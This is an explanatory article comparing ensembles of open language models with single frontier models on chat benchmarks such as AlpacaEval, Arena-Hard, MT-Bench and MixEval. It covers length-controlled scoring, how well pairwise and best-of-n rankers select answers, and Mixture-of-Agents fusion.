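# Ensembles of Open Language Models versus One Strong Model on Chat Benchmarks

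## What is being compared, and how do chat benchmarks score it?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer users' requests, which are called prompts. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others release open models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

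In 2023 and 2024 the frontier models, meaning the strongest single models available at the time, were mostly private: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for instance, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Open models trailed them. But somebody who can run one open model can usually run several, and researchers began to ask whether a group of weaker models answering together could match one strong model. A system that draws several answers to one prompt, from one or more models, and returns a single answer is an ensemble. During 2024 some ensembles built only from open models scored above GPT-4o on some chat benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed rule for scoring the answers.)

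The comparison is uneven because the frontier model answers once, while the ensemble may make a dozen model calls before it returns anything. If the ensemble wins, the cause could be the variety of its models, the extra computing, or the way the benchmark scores answers.

### One prompt, several answers

An ensemble first collects candidates, the answers to a prompt that it will later rank or fuse. These can come from several different models or from repeated sampling, which means drawing several answers from one model at a temperature above zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of each next word. Near zero, the model writes almost the same answer every time. Any model that writes candidates is called a proposer.

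Candidate responses can come from different models, which may fail on different prompts, so one model can answer well where another fails. Samples from a single model share its weaknesses, but if that model is the best one available, no candidate comes from a weaker one.

Suppose there are three candidate answers. The first recommends only six minutes in boiling water. The second recommends six minutes followed by a dip in cold water, but leaves out that the egg should go into water that is already boiling. The third recommends ten minutes, which gives a hard yolk, but usefully adds that an egg straight from the fridge needs a little longer.

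The simplest way to use the three answers is to select one. A ranker, a model that orders candidates by quality, picks the top answer, and the ensemble returns it unchanged. The ranker may be an ordinary chat model instructed to compare answers, or a reward model, which is trained to score an answer by how much people would like it. The plainest version is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and returns the one the ranker scores highest. Here, a decent ranker would return the first or second answer, so the user wouldn't see the third answer's remark about fridge-cold eggs. Selection can never do better than the best candidate. Researchers call the score from always picking the best candidate oracle selection, and the gap between it and the real score shows how much the ranker's mistakes lower the score.

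Fusion can produce an answer better than any of the candidates, because a fuser reads them all and writes a new one. In the egg example, it could recommend six minutes in water that is already boiling, a little more for an egg from the fridge, then cold water to stop the cooking, which is better than all three originals. It could also have averaged six and ten minutes and ruined the egg. Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) stacks this step in layers, so that each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. Papers on MoA call the fuser the aggregator. Self-MoA is the same procedure with every candidate sampled from one model.

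A third approach adds a critic before the final answer. The critic lists the candidates' strengths and weaknesses: ten minutes is too long, the second answer omits the starting temperature, the first omits the cooling. It doesn't answer the user itself. A ranker can use the list to choose an answer, or a fuser or one of the proposers can use it to revise, so the benefit of the criticism depends on how well that later step uses it.

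The fused answer about the egg is better than all three candidates. It is also longer than the first and probably longer than the other two. If the scorer prefers long answers, the fused answer will win for both its quality and its length, and the final score won't show how much each contributed.

### Who keeps score

Nobody can write an answer key for a prompt like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", so one way to score the replies is to ask people. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. These votes are slow and expensive to collect. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) estimate that rating one model this way costs about $2,936, assuming five cents a vote. Most chat benchmarks therefore use a judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for this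 practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

Most of the argument over ensembles relies on four benchmarks. The table gives their original settings. The first three rows follow the list in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents open-source software for running such benchmarks with any judge.

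| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline answer | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | none | GPT-4 | grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 Preview | win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 hard prompts | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Preview | win rate |
| MixEval | 4,000 questions (1,000 in MixEval-Hard) | none; a reference answer for each question | GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a marker only | share correct |

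GPT-4 Preview is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4-0314 is the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge rates a system's answer above the fixed baseline answer.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the four benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions by hand in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the user requests a blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge model grades one system's answer at a time. This avoids having to compare every pair of systems, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single grades can miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

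*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well chat benchmarks separate models, using 20 leading models from April 2024. It counted a pair of models as separated if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval separated 83.2%, and the paper's own Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. A lead of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore very weak evidence that an ensemble is better than a strong model.

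### Taking length out of the win rate

AlpacaEval directly compares a system's answers with a baseline's on 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge receives both answers in random order and returns the probability that the system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100. A system that gave exactly the baseline's answers would score 50%.

A model's raw win rate is easy to inflate by prompting it for more detail. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told GPT-4 Preview, the baseline model, to answer with as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told the same model to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

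Their remedy is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. They fit it to the judge's verdicts and then use it to predict what the verdicts would have been if the two answers had been equally long. AlpacaEval has a single fixed baseline, so the formula can take this form:

P(system wins) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers give more and negative numbers less. Inside the brackets:

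- θ is the general gap in quality between the system and the baseline, the same on every instruction.
- φ · tanh(d / s) is the length term. Here d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge when it compares this system with the baseline.
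- ψ · γ is the instruction term. γ stands for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ for how much the system's results depend on that difficulty. A system that is relatively good at coding, say, can gain here on the coding prompts without gaining everywhere.

To get the length-controlled win rate, one deletes the length term, computes the probability again for each instruction and averages.

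An example with invented coefficients shows how much length can affect the score. Suppose θ is 0.3, φ is 0.8, and the instruction term is −0.1. The system's answer is 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, and s is also 1,000, so d / s is 1. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The sum in the brackets is 0.3 + 0.61 − 0.1 = 0.81, which the logistic function turns into a raw 69% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the corrected chance is 55%, so length accounts for 14 of the 19 percentage points above 50%. If the answer were 3,000 characters longer than the baseline's, the raw figure would rise only to 73%, because tanh levels off, and the corrected figure would still be 55%.

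Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each system, so adding a new system doesn't change older scores. They also add a mild penalty on φ, which makes it harder for builders to exploit the correction by truncating the answers their system does badly on.

The correction changes the scores of real systems substantially. When GPT-4 Preview is instructed to be detailed, its score drops from 64.3% to 51.6%, close to the 50% it should get. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction raised the scores of terse private models. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4%, and the standard GPT-4 from 23.6% to 38.1%. Several open systems with long answers fell. One of them, a best-of-16 system built on the open model Mistral, was an ensemble in the sense used here. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters against the baseline's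 2,049. After the correction, its score dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and it fell eight places.

Best-of-16 can raise win rates even after controlling for length. The same leaderboard listed the Samba-CoE v0.2 system with and without it. Best-of-16 raised the system's raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and its length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%, a gain about three quarters as large.

The length-corrected score probably tracks human opinion better. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order, though the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The formula corrects only for length, so a judge's bias toward lists or its own style still affects the score. The correction is also a problem for fusers in particular, because a fused answer tends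 to be longer as a result of containing more, and a regression that uses only the character count cannot cleanly separate useful additions from padding.

Another limit is that the prompts are relatively simple. The benchmark's makers chose them to resemble what users asked in the demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The software's description, PyPI's *alpaca eval*, warns that they may not represent advanced use.

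### Harder prompts, and questions with answers

Arena-Hard filters out easy prompts. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving, and gave it one point for each it had. The researchers removed prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

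The judging is more elaborate than AlpacaEval's. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the system's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. A large loss can therefore count for more than a narrow one. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, so each system receives 1,000 judgments. A Bradley–Terry model converts these into a win rate by estimating a strength for each system. The difference between two systems' strengths predicts how often one will beat the other.

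Selecting for hard prompts narrows their range. Ni and colleagues compared the topics of several benchmarks with those of questions collected from the web and found that Arena-Hard leans heavily towards technical subjects. An ensemble of models that are good at code could score well on it and be ordinary at everything else.

All three benchmarks depend on a judge that may not have the right answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten math questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With its ordinary instructions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the questions it misgraded, but the answers it was shown misled it.

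MixEval uses reference answers throughout. Ni and colleagues mined real questions from a large web crawl and matched each one to the most similar question in a pool of existing benchmarks that come with answers. The resulting benchmark covers roughly the topics people ask about and is marked like an exam. Trivia questions from TriviaQA make up 31% of it, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, make up another 21%. MixEval uses GPT-3.5 Turbo only to extract the chosen option from replies to multiple-choice questions and to score other replies against the reference. Eloquence should therefore have very little effect on the score. However, the questions are short factual and reasoning ones, about 23 tokens long on average (a token is a word or part of one), so MixEval doesn't measure how well a fuser writes a rounded, well-organised reply.

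Leading models had passed 88% on MixEval by 2024, so Ni and colleagues also drew a harder subset, MixEval-Hard. They scored each question by how many models got it wrong, giving more weight to the mistakes of accurate models, and favoured questions with high scores. The gap that an open ensemble has to close is wider on this subset. GPT-4o scored 87.9% on the full set and 64.7% on MixEval-Hard, compared with 84.0% and 55.9% for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

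### What is left of these benchmarks in 2026

The baselines on these benchmarks are now old, and small open models have caught up with them. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight open models, each with at most 9 billion parameters (the weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size), on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and both versions of Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. It also uses newer baselines, OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones. The figures below are win rates in percent.

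| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (thinking) | 78 | 81 | 50 | 85 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54 | 53 | 15 | 71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 44 | 51 | 13 | 63 |
| SmolLM3-3B (thinking) | 28 | 24 | 4 | 37 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global 3.35B | 15 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | 13 | 2 | 17 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

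A single open model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card, now beats GPT-4 Preview's stored answers on AlpacaEval about four times in five. In 2024, it took a group of much larger open models to get a result that drew similar attention.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the official ones. Lushtaku and colleagues used a different judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, which scored each pair of answers from 0 to 10 in one order only, and they applied no length correction. They also changed MT-Bench to compare each answer with GPT-4's, so its column shows a win rate instead of the usual grade. Qwen's lead is large enough that it would probably remain under the official scoring, but Olmo-3-7B-Think's lead, at 54%, might not.

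AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard are very likely saturated for comparing frontier models. A 9-billion-parameter model already wins around 80% of the time, so all stronger models must fit in the top fifth of the scale. Both benchmarks still work for comparing small open models. Lushtaku and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and on both benchmarks each larger model beat the smaller ones by more than the margin of error. MT-Bench could not separate them all, much as it had failed to separate the leading models of 2024. Arena-Hard v2.0 has the most room left, since the best of the eight models only draws level with its baselines and the second-best wins 15% of the time.

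The official scoring is also disappearing, because OpenAI is retiring the judge models. The baseline answers are stored text and will remain available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down GPT-4 Preview, the judge for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, on 26 March 2026. It will shut down the GPT-4 version that grades MT-Bench and the GPT-3.5 Turbo version that marks MixEval on 23 October 2026. AlpacaEval's leaderboard had already stopped updating; Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary entry, dates its last official update to 27 December 2024. MixEval is the least affected, since another model can check a reply against a reference answer with little change in the result. For the other three, scores from 2023 and 2024 remain comparable with each other where the judge was the same, but nobody can now add a 2026 model to that series on equal terms. OpenAI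 will also shut down the replacement judge, GPT-4.1, which is the default for Arena-Hard v2.0, on 14 January 2027.

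## How does a ranker choose among many answers, and what does it gain?

An ensemble that only selects among answers can beat its best model only if other models sometimes write better answers and the ranker picks them. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) tested this in *LLM-Blender* on 11 open models from that year, including Vicuna, Open Assistant and Alpaca. They ran every model on 5,000 test prompts, had ChatGPT compare all 55 pairs of answers to each prompt, and ranked the answers by wins.

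No model dominated. Vicuna ranked first most often, on 21.22% of prompts. Open Assistant had the best average rank, 3.90, but ranked first on only 12.61%. These figures probably make the models look more complementary than they are. Some answer has to rank first, so 11 samples from a single model would also split the first places, at about 9% each. The better test is how much a ranker gains without access to ChatGPT's judgments.

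### PairRanker

Most rankers, including ordinary reward models, score each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues expected this to fail when two answers differ only slightly, so their ranker, PairRanker, compares two at a time. PairRanker is a small language model with 400 million parameters that takes the prompt, candidate A and candidate B as a single sequence, in that order, with a marker in front of each. It processes the whole sequence together, so its representation of A can depend on B's content. It produces one vector for the prompt and one for each candidate. A small final network uses the prompt's vector and A's to score A, then scores B the same way. A is ranked higher if its score minus B's is positive.

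The training data came from MixInstruct, a dataset of 110,000 prompts that Jiang and colleagues assembled and ran through all 11 models. In each training pair, the answer with the higher BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well a text matches a reference answer, counted as better. ChatGPT compared answers only for the test prompts. The order of the two answers can affect which one a model like this picks, so the researchers shuffled the order during training. The trained ranker then picked the same answer in both orders more than 90% of the time.

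To rank candidates, PairRanker compares every pair in both orders and stores the score differences in a matrix. Each row shows how strongly the ranker prefers one candidate to each of the others. Jiang and colleagues give an example with five candidates.

| | over 1 | over 2 | over 3 | over 4 | over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | – | 1.27 | 1.28 | −3.93 | −4.79 |
| Candidate 2 | −1.32 | – | −1.69 | −4.14 | −4.74 |
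| Candidate 3 | −1.40 | 0.12 | – | −4.18 | −4.74 |
| Candidate 4 | 2.58 | 3.83 | 3.82 | – | 0.57 |
| Candidate 5 | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.33 | −1.07 | – |

The paper offers three ways to read a winner from the matrix, and here they disagree.

- MaxLogits adds up a candidate's row and subtracts its column, so the size of every win and loss counts. Candidate 4 gets 10.80 + 13.32 = 24.12. Candidate 5 gets 11.15 + 13.70 = 24.85 and wins.
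- MaxWins counts only the number of victories. Candidate 4 wins all eight of its comparisons. Candidate 5 wins six, because it loses to candidate 4 in both orders.
- A single bubble-sort pass keeps the best candidate so far and compares it with the next one. Candidate 1 beats 2 and 3 but loses to 4, and 4 then beats 5. Candidate 4 wins.

MaxLogits ranks candidate 5 first because its wider margins over the three weak answers outweigh its loss to the only serious rival. The paper's figure shows only the bubble-sort order, so it is easy to miss that the two totals disagree. The disagreement would matter to a user who receives the top answer unchanged, but it makes almost no difference in the full LLM-Blender system, which passes the top three answers to a fuser. Those are candidates 4, 5 and 1 under either total.

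The methods differ much more in computation than in results. The full matrix takes n(n − 1) runs of the ranker, or 110 for 11 candidates. A bubble-sort pass needs only ten comparisons, or 20 runs if it checks both orders. (The 110 runs can happen in parallel, while each bubble-sort comparison needs the previous winner.) Jiang and colleagues use MaxLogits by default and describe it as much better than MaxWins, but the methods' published scores are close. When they reranked news summaries from one model, MaxLogits scored 47.39 for word overlap with the reference summary, and the other two both scored 47.29. The bubble-sort pass scored slightly higher than the others on a task of writing sentences from given concepts.

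### What ranking and fusion each added

The fuser, GenFuser, is a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Flan-T5. It takes the prompt and PairRanker's top three answers as input. The table shows how ChatGPT ranked the results. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which a system's answer was at least as good as the named model's.

| System | Average rank | In top three | vs Open Assistant | vs Vicuna |
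|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 6.14 | 29.05% | 36.91% | 37.75% |
| Vicuna | 4.13 | 52.88% | – | – |
| Open Assistant | 3.90 | 51.98% | – | 62.78% |
| PairRanker alone | 3.20 | 65.12% | 57.79% | 54.76% |
| PairRanker and GenFuser | 3.01 | 68.59% | 77.72% | 70.73% |

The paper's introduction reports an average rank of 3.2 for the full system, but the results table lists that figure for the ranker alone. The ranker alone accounts for 0.70 of the 0.89 places in average rank that the full system gains over Open Assistant, and for about 12 of the 16 percentage points it gains over Vicuna in top-three finishes.

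Fusion does better than ranking alone in the last two columns. PairRanker's choices matched or beat Open Assistant on 57.79% of prompts, compared with 64.77% for Vicuna alone. This may be because the ranker mainly avoids bad answers, which improves the average rank without often beating a good model head to head. Adding GenFuser raised PairRanker's figure by 20 percentage points.

Besides giving GenFuser three answers to read, Jiang and colleagues trained it to reproduce MixInstruct's reference answers, about 93% of which came from ChatGPT or GPT-4. This gave it another advantage, because ChatGPT judged the results with the reference answer in view. On BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference, the fused answers scored 79.09, while always choosing the best of the 11 candidates would have scored 77.67. Some of that improvement probably comes from training to write like the references.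 Testing a 3-billion-parameter model with the same training but no candidates to read would show how much, but the paper's main comparison has no such control.

### A formula for the gain

A little probability shows how much selection alone can gain. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the ranker's scores correlate r with true quality. Convert the scores to standard units, so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a candidate with score z has an expected quality of r · s · z above the average. Under best-of-n, the winner's z is the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If e_n is the expected value of that largest draw, then

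expected gain over a random candidate = r · s · e_n

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same result and also shows why extra samples help less and less. For any positive number a, exp(a · e_n) is at most the expected value of exp(a · largest draw). The largest of n positive terms is at most their sum, so this in turn is at most n · exp(a²/2). Taking logarithms gives e_n ≤ (ln n)/a + a/2. The right-hand side is smallest when a = √(2 ln n), and the limit is then

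e_n ≤ √(2 ln n)

The logarithm grows slowly, and its square root grows even more slowly. The next table shows the expected gain, in units of s, for perfect, good and weak rankers.

| Candidates | r = 1 (e_n) | r = 0.7 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.68 |

If the answers to a prompt have a spread s of one point on a ten-point scale, a perfect ranker choosing among six gains 1.27 points and the weak ranker gains a third of a point. Even with 100 candidates, the weak ranker gains less than the good ranker with four. Improving the ranker therefore usually helps more than drawing more samples, at least after the first handful. The spread matters just as much, because even a perfect ranker gains little when the candidates are about equally good.

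The formula measures the gain over an average candidate. In an ensemble of different models, the average candidate is worse than the best model's answer, so selection must make up that difference before it improves on the best model. In LLM-Blender, picking at random gave an average rank of 6.14, and PairRanker improved it to 3.20. Always using Open Assistant would have given 3.90, about three quarters of that improvement, while generating one answer per prompt instead of eleven.

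### Choosing within a prompt

By the formula, the ranker should also recover a share r of the gain from perfect selection, s · e_n. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this share on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 was the ranker and scored each answer from 0 to 100.

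Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but the ranker achieved only 21.0% of the gain a perfect ranker would achieve. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Most of that 0.47 comes from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get poor ones. A ranker that detects only this difference will correlate well with the reference scores overall, but it can't choose among four answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. Within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and this is the r that belongs in the formula.

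Landesberg repeated the test with five other models as rankers, on about 500 of the prompts.

| Ranker | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of perfect gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

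The within-prompt correlation predicts the recovered share to within six percentage points in every case, even though the formula assumes normal distributions. The table shows how much the choice of ranker matters, but it is less reliable as a ranking of the five models because the reference scores are only proxies for what people would prefer. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model in the group, would capture less than a fifth of the available gain.

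GPT-5 struggled partly because it used only about 20 different scores. Two thirds of the pairs within a prompt tied, so the choice between them was random. Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two answers together and asked which was better, much as PairRanker does. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the recovered share rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both shares are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Still, on the pairs that had tied under separate scoring, the new method gave a verdict on nearly all and was right 78.5% of the time.

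This supports Jiang and colleagues' case for comparing answers directly, although the advantage may not hold under a fixed budget. In a best-of-4 test that counted every token, comparing every pair of answers did worse than scoring each answer once.

The recovered share also depends on the kind of candidates. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's share rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. Rankers are evidently far better at rejecting bad answers than at choosing among good ones. LLM-Blender's pool contained several weak models, so PairRanker had many easy rejections. Answers from closely matched models, or repeated samples from one model, are harder to rank. In a pilot with several samples from one model, the recovered share was only 2.2%, but the pilot had just 24 prompts, so this is weak evidence.

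### When more samples make the answer worse

The formula implies that an extra sample never hurts as long as r is positive, provided the ranker is equally reliable at every level of quality. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) argues that rankers are less reliable near the top, where training examples are scarce and differences are subtle, and best-of-n picks its answer there. With 64 candidates, the winner's score is above the ranker's 99th percentile about half the time. A ranker that seems reliable on average can therefore still misjudge the answers it returns.

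Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as n grows. They treat the ranker's score as true quality plus an error, with quality limited to a fixed range. The outcome depends on how the errors behave at the extremes:

- With normally distributed errors, very large errors are so rare that a very high score still requires high quality. More samples keep helping.
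- With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, the gain levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes turn up regularly, the top score eventually says nothing about quality. The returned answer is then no better than a random one, and all the benefit of the first samples disappears.
- If the errors are normal but largest on bad answers, the winner can end up worse than a random candidate.

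Ordinary tests of a ranker may not reveal these failures. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the ranker ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n still got worse as n grew. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases like this, where the ranker's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

On chat prompts, choosing from more answers can lower the quality of the chosen answer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used a 1.4-billion-parameter model's answers to instructions from AlpacaFarm, a research set of chat-style tasks, with 12,600 answers per prompt. They treated an established reward model's score as true quality and trained much smaller reward models, with about 44 million parameters, to imitate its preferences. In some runs, they corrupted a quarter of the training labels. With some of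 these noisy rankers, true quality rose at first and then fell as the number of answers increased. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a similar result from the original AlpacaFarm study, in which quality declined beyond 16 samples when 25% of the labels were wrong. That noise level is realistic, since human annotators disagree with each other about that often. The tiny rankers are less realistic, and no people rated the answers in Khalaf and colleagues' experiment.

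Selection among many answers works much better with a stronger reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Selecting with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while selecting with one of 7 billion raised it by 13.1%. Their more cautious method, which stops favouring higher scores beyond a set point, turned the weak reward model's loss into a gain of 0.9% but did no better than plain best-of-n with the strong one. Combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, and each extra model requires more computation.

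Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable average quality, even when n is chosen well. But most chat benchmarks report win rates rather than average quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that can only draw answers and score them. Anyone building an ensemble for AlpacaEval therefore has little reason to look for a better selection rule.

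Drawing more candidates also seems to rarely reduce quality at the sizes ensembles use. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scored eighth of the answers were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Accuracy on that task fell 7.6 percentage points between one candidate and 32 even with Nemotron-340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. None of the five tasks was open-ended chat, where heavy-tailed errors could be more common. Still, an ensemble with a dozen candidates and a weak ranker is more likely to gain little from the extra samples than to lose quality because of them. Gui and colleagues also tried limiting the number of candidates wherever separate data showed a decline. This gained 9.2 points on the six failing combinations and less than one point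 on average across all 65.

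## Can a fused answer be better than every answer that went into it?

LLM-Blender used a specially trained fuser to improve on its ranker's choices. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary chat models with only a written instruction, and its system of open models outscored GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Three layers, thirteen calls

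The standard MoA system uses six open models: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX. In the first layer, each model answers the prompt alone. In the second, each model reads all six answers and writes a new one. In the third, Qwen1.5-110B reads the six new answers and writes the final reply. Each reply therefore takes 13 model calls.

In the paper's notation, layer i works like this:

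y_i = ⊕[ A_i,1(x_i), …, A_i,n(x_i) ] + x_1,  x_(i+1) = y_i

Here x_1 is the user's prompt, A_i,j is the j-th model in layer i, and x_i is the text that the models in that layer receive. ⊕ puts their answers into a numbered list under the fusing instructions, and + joins two pieces of text. Each layer receives the original prompt and the previous layer's answers, but nothing older. If all six models in the second layer drop a detail from the first layer's answers, the final fuser never receives it.

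The one-paragraph fusing instructions tell the model to evaluate the answers critically, since some may be biased or wrong, and to combine them into a single high-quality reply rather than simply copy them. They also ask for a "comprehensive" reply, which probably encourages length.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes, "I want to talk about 'Smooth', a song by Rob Thomas." In the first layer, Llama's answer corrects this by describing the song as a collaboration between Thomas, the singer of Matchbox Twenty, and the guitarist Carlos Santana. WizardLM's answer includes the song's 12 weeks at the top of the Billboard Hot 100, and Qwen1.5-110B's describes its mix of rock, pop and Latin music. Each of the six models then receives all of these answers and rewrites its own, and Qwen1.5-110B fuses the rewrites. The paper prints only the original answers and a fused one, which opens with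 Llama's correction and includes both the chart record and the mix of styles.

AlpacaEval's judge gave WizardLM's answer a 0.99 probability of beating the baseline. Qwen1.5-110B's answer got 0.35, and the other four got 0.00, including Llama's, which had supplied the correction. The fused answer contains more than WizardLM's but also got 0.99, because WizardLM's score was already too close to the maximum of 1 for the added content to raise it noticeably.

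### A win, a tie and a loss

Wang and colleagues ran each MoA system three times and averaged the scores. The AlpacaEval scores below are length-controlled. MoA-Lite is a cheaper version with two layers and Qwen1.5-72B as the fuser.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoA with GPT-4o as final fuser | 65.7 | 90.3 | 9.40 |
| MoA, open models only | 65.1 | 77.4 | 9.25 |
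| MoA-Lite, open models only | 59.3 | 71.3 | 9.18 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 57.5 | 79.2 | 9.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0 | 82.0 | 9.31 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 51.3 | 71.3 | 8.78 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 56.4 | 8.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 46.6 | 8.94 |

On AlpacaEval, the open system beat GPT-4o by 7.6 points and WizardLM, its best member, by 13.8. Both margins are much larger than the standard deviation of its score between runs, which was 0.6.

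The MT-Bench results are closer to a tie. The open system led GPT-4o by 0.06, less than its standard deviation of 0.10, and trailed GPT-4 Turbo by the same amount. The lead over GPT-4o came entirely from the first question in each conversation (9.44 against 9.31), as both scored 9.07 on the follow-up questions.

On Arena-Hard, the open system scored below GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-4 Preview, which scored 78.7. MoA-Lite only matched WizardLM answering alone. One possible reason is that the other models' answers were less useful to WizardLM on these harder, more technical prompts. The next-best member trailed it by 15 points on Arena-Hard but by only 7 on AlpacaEval.

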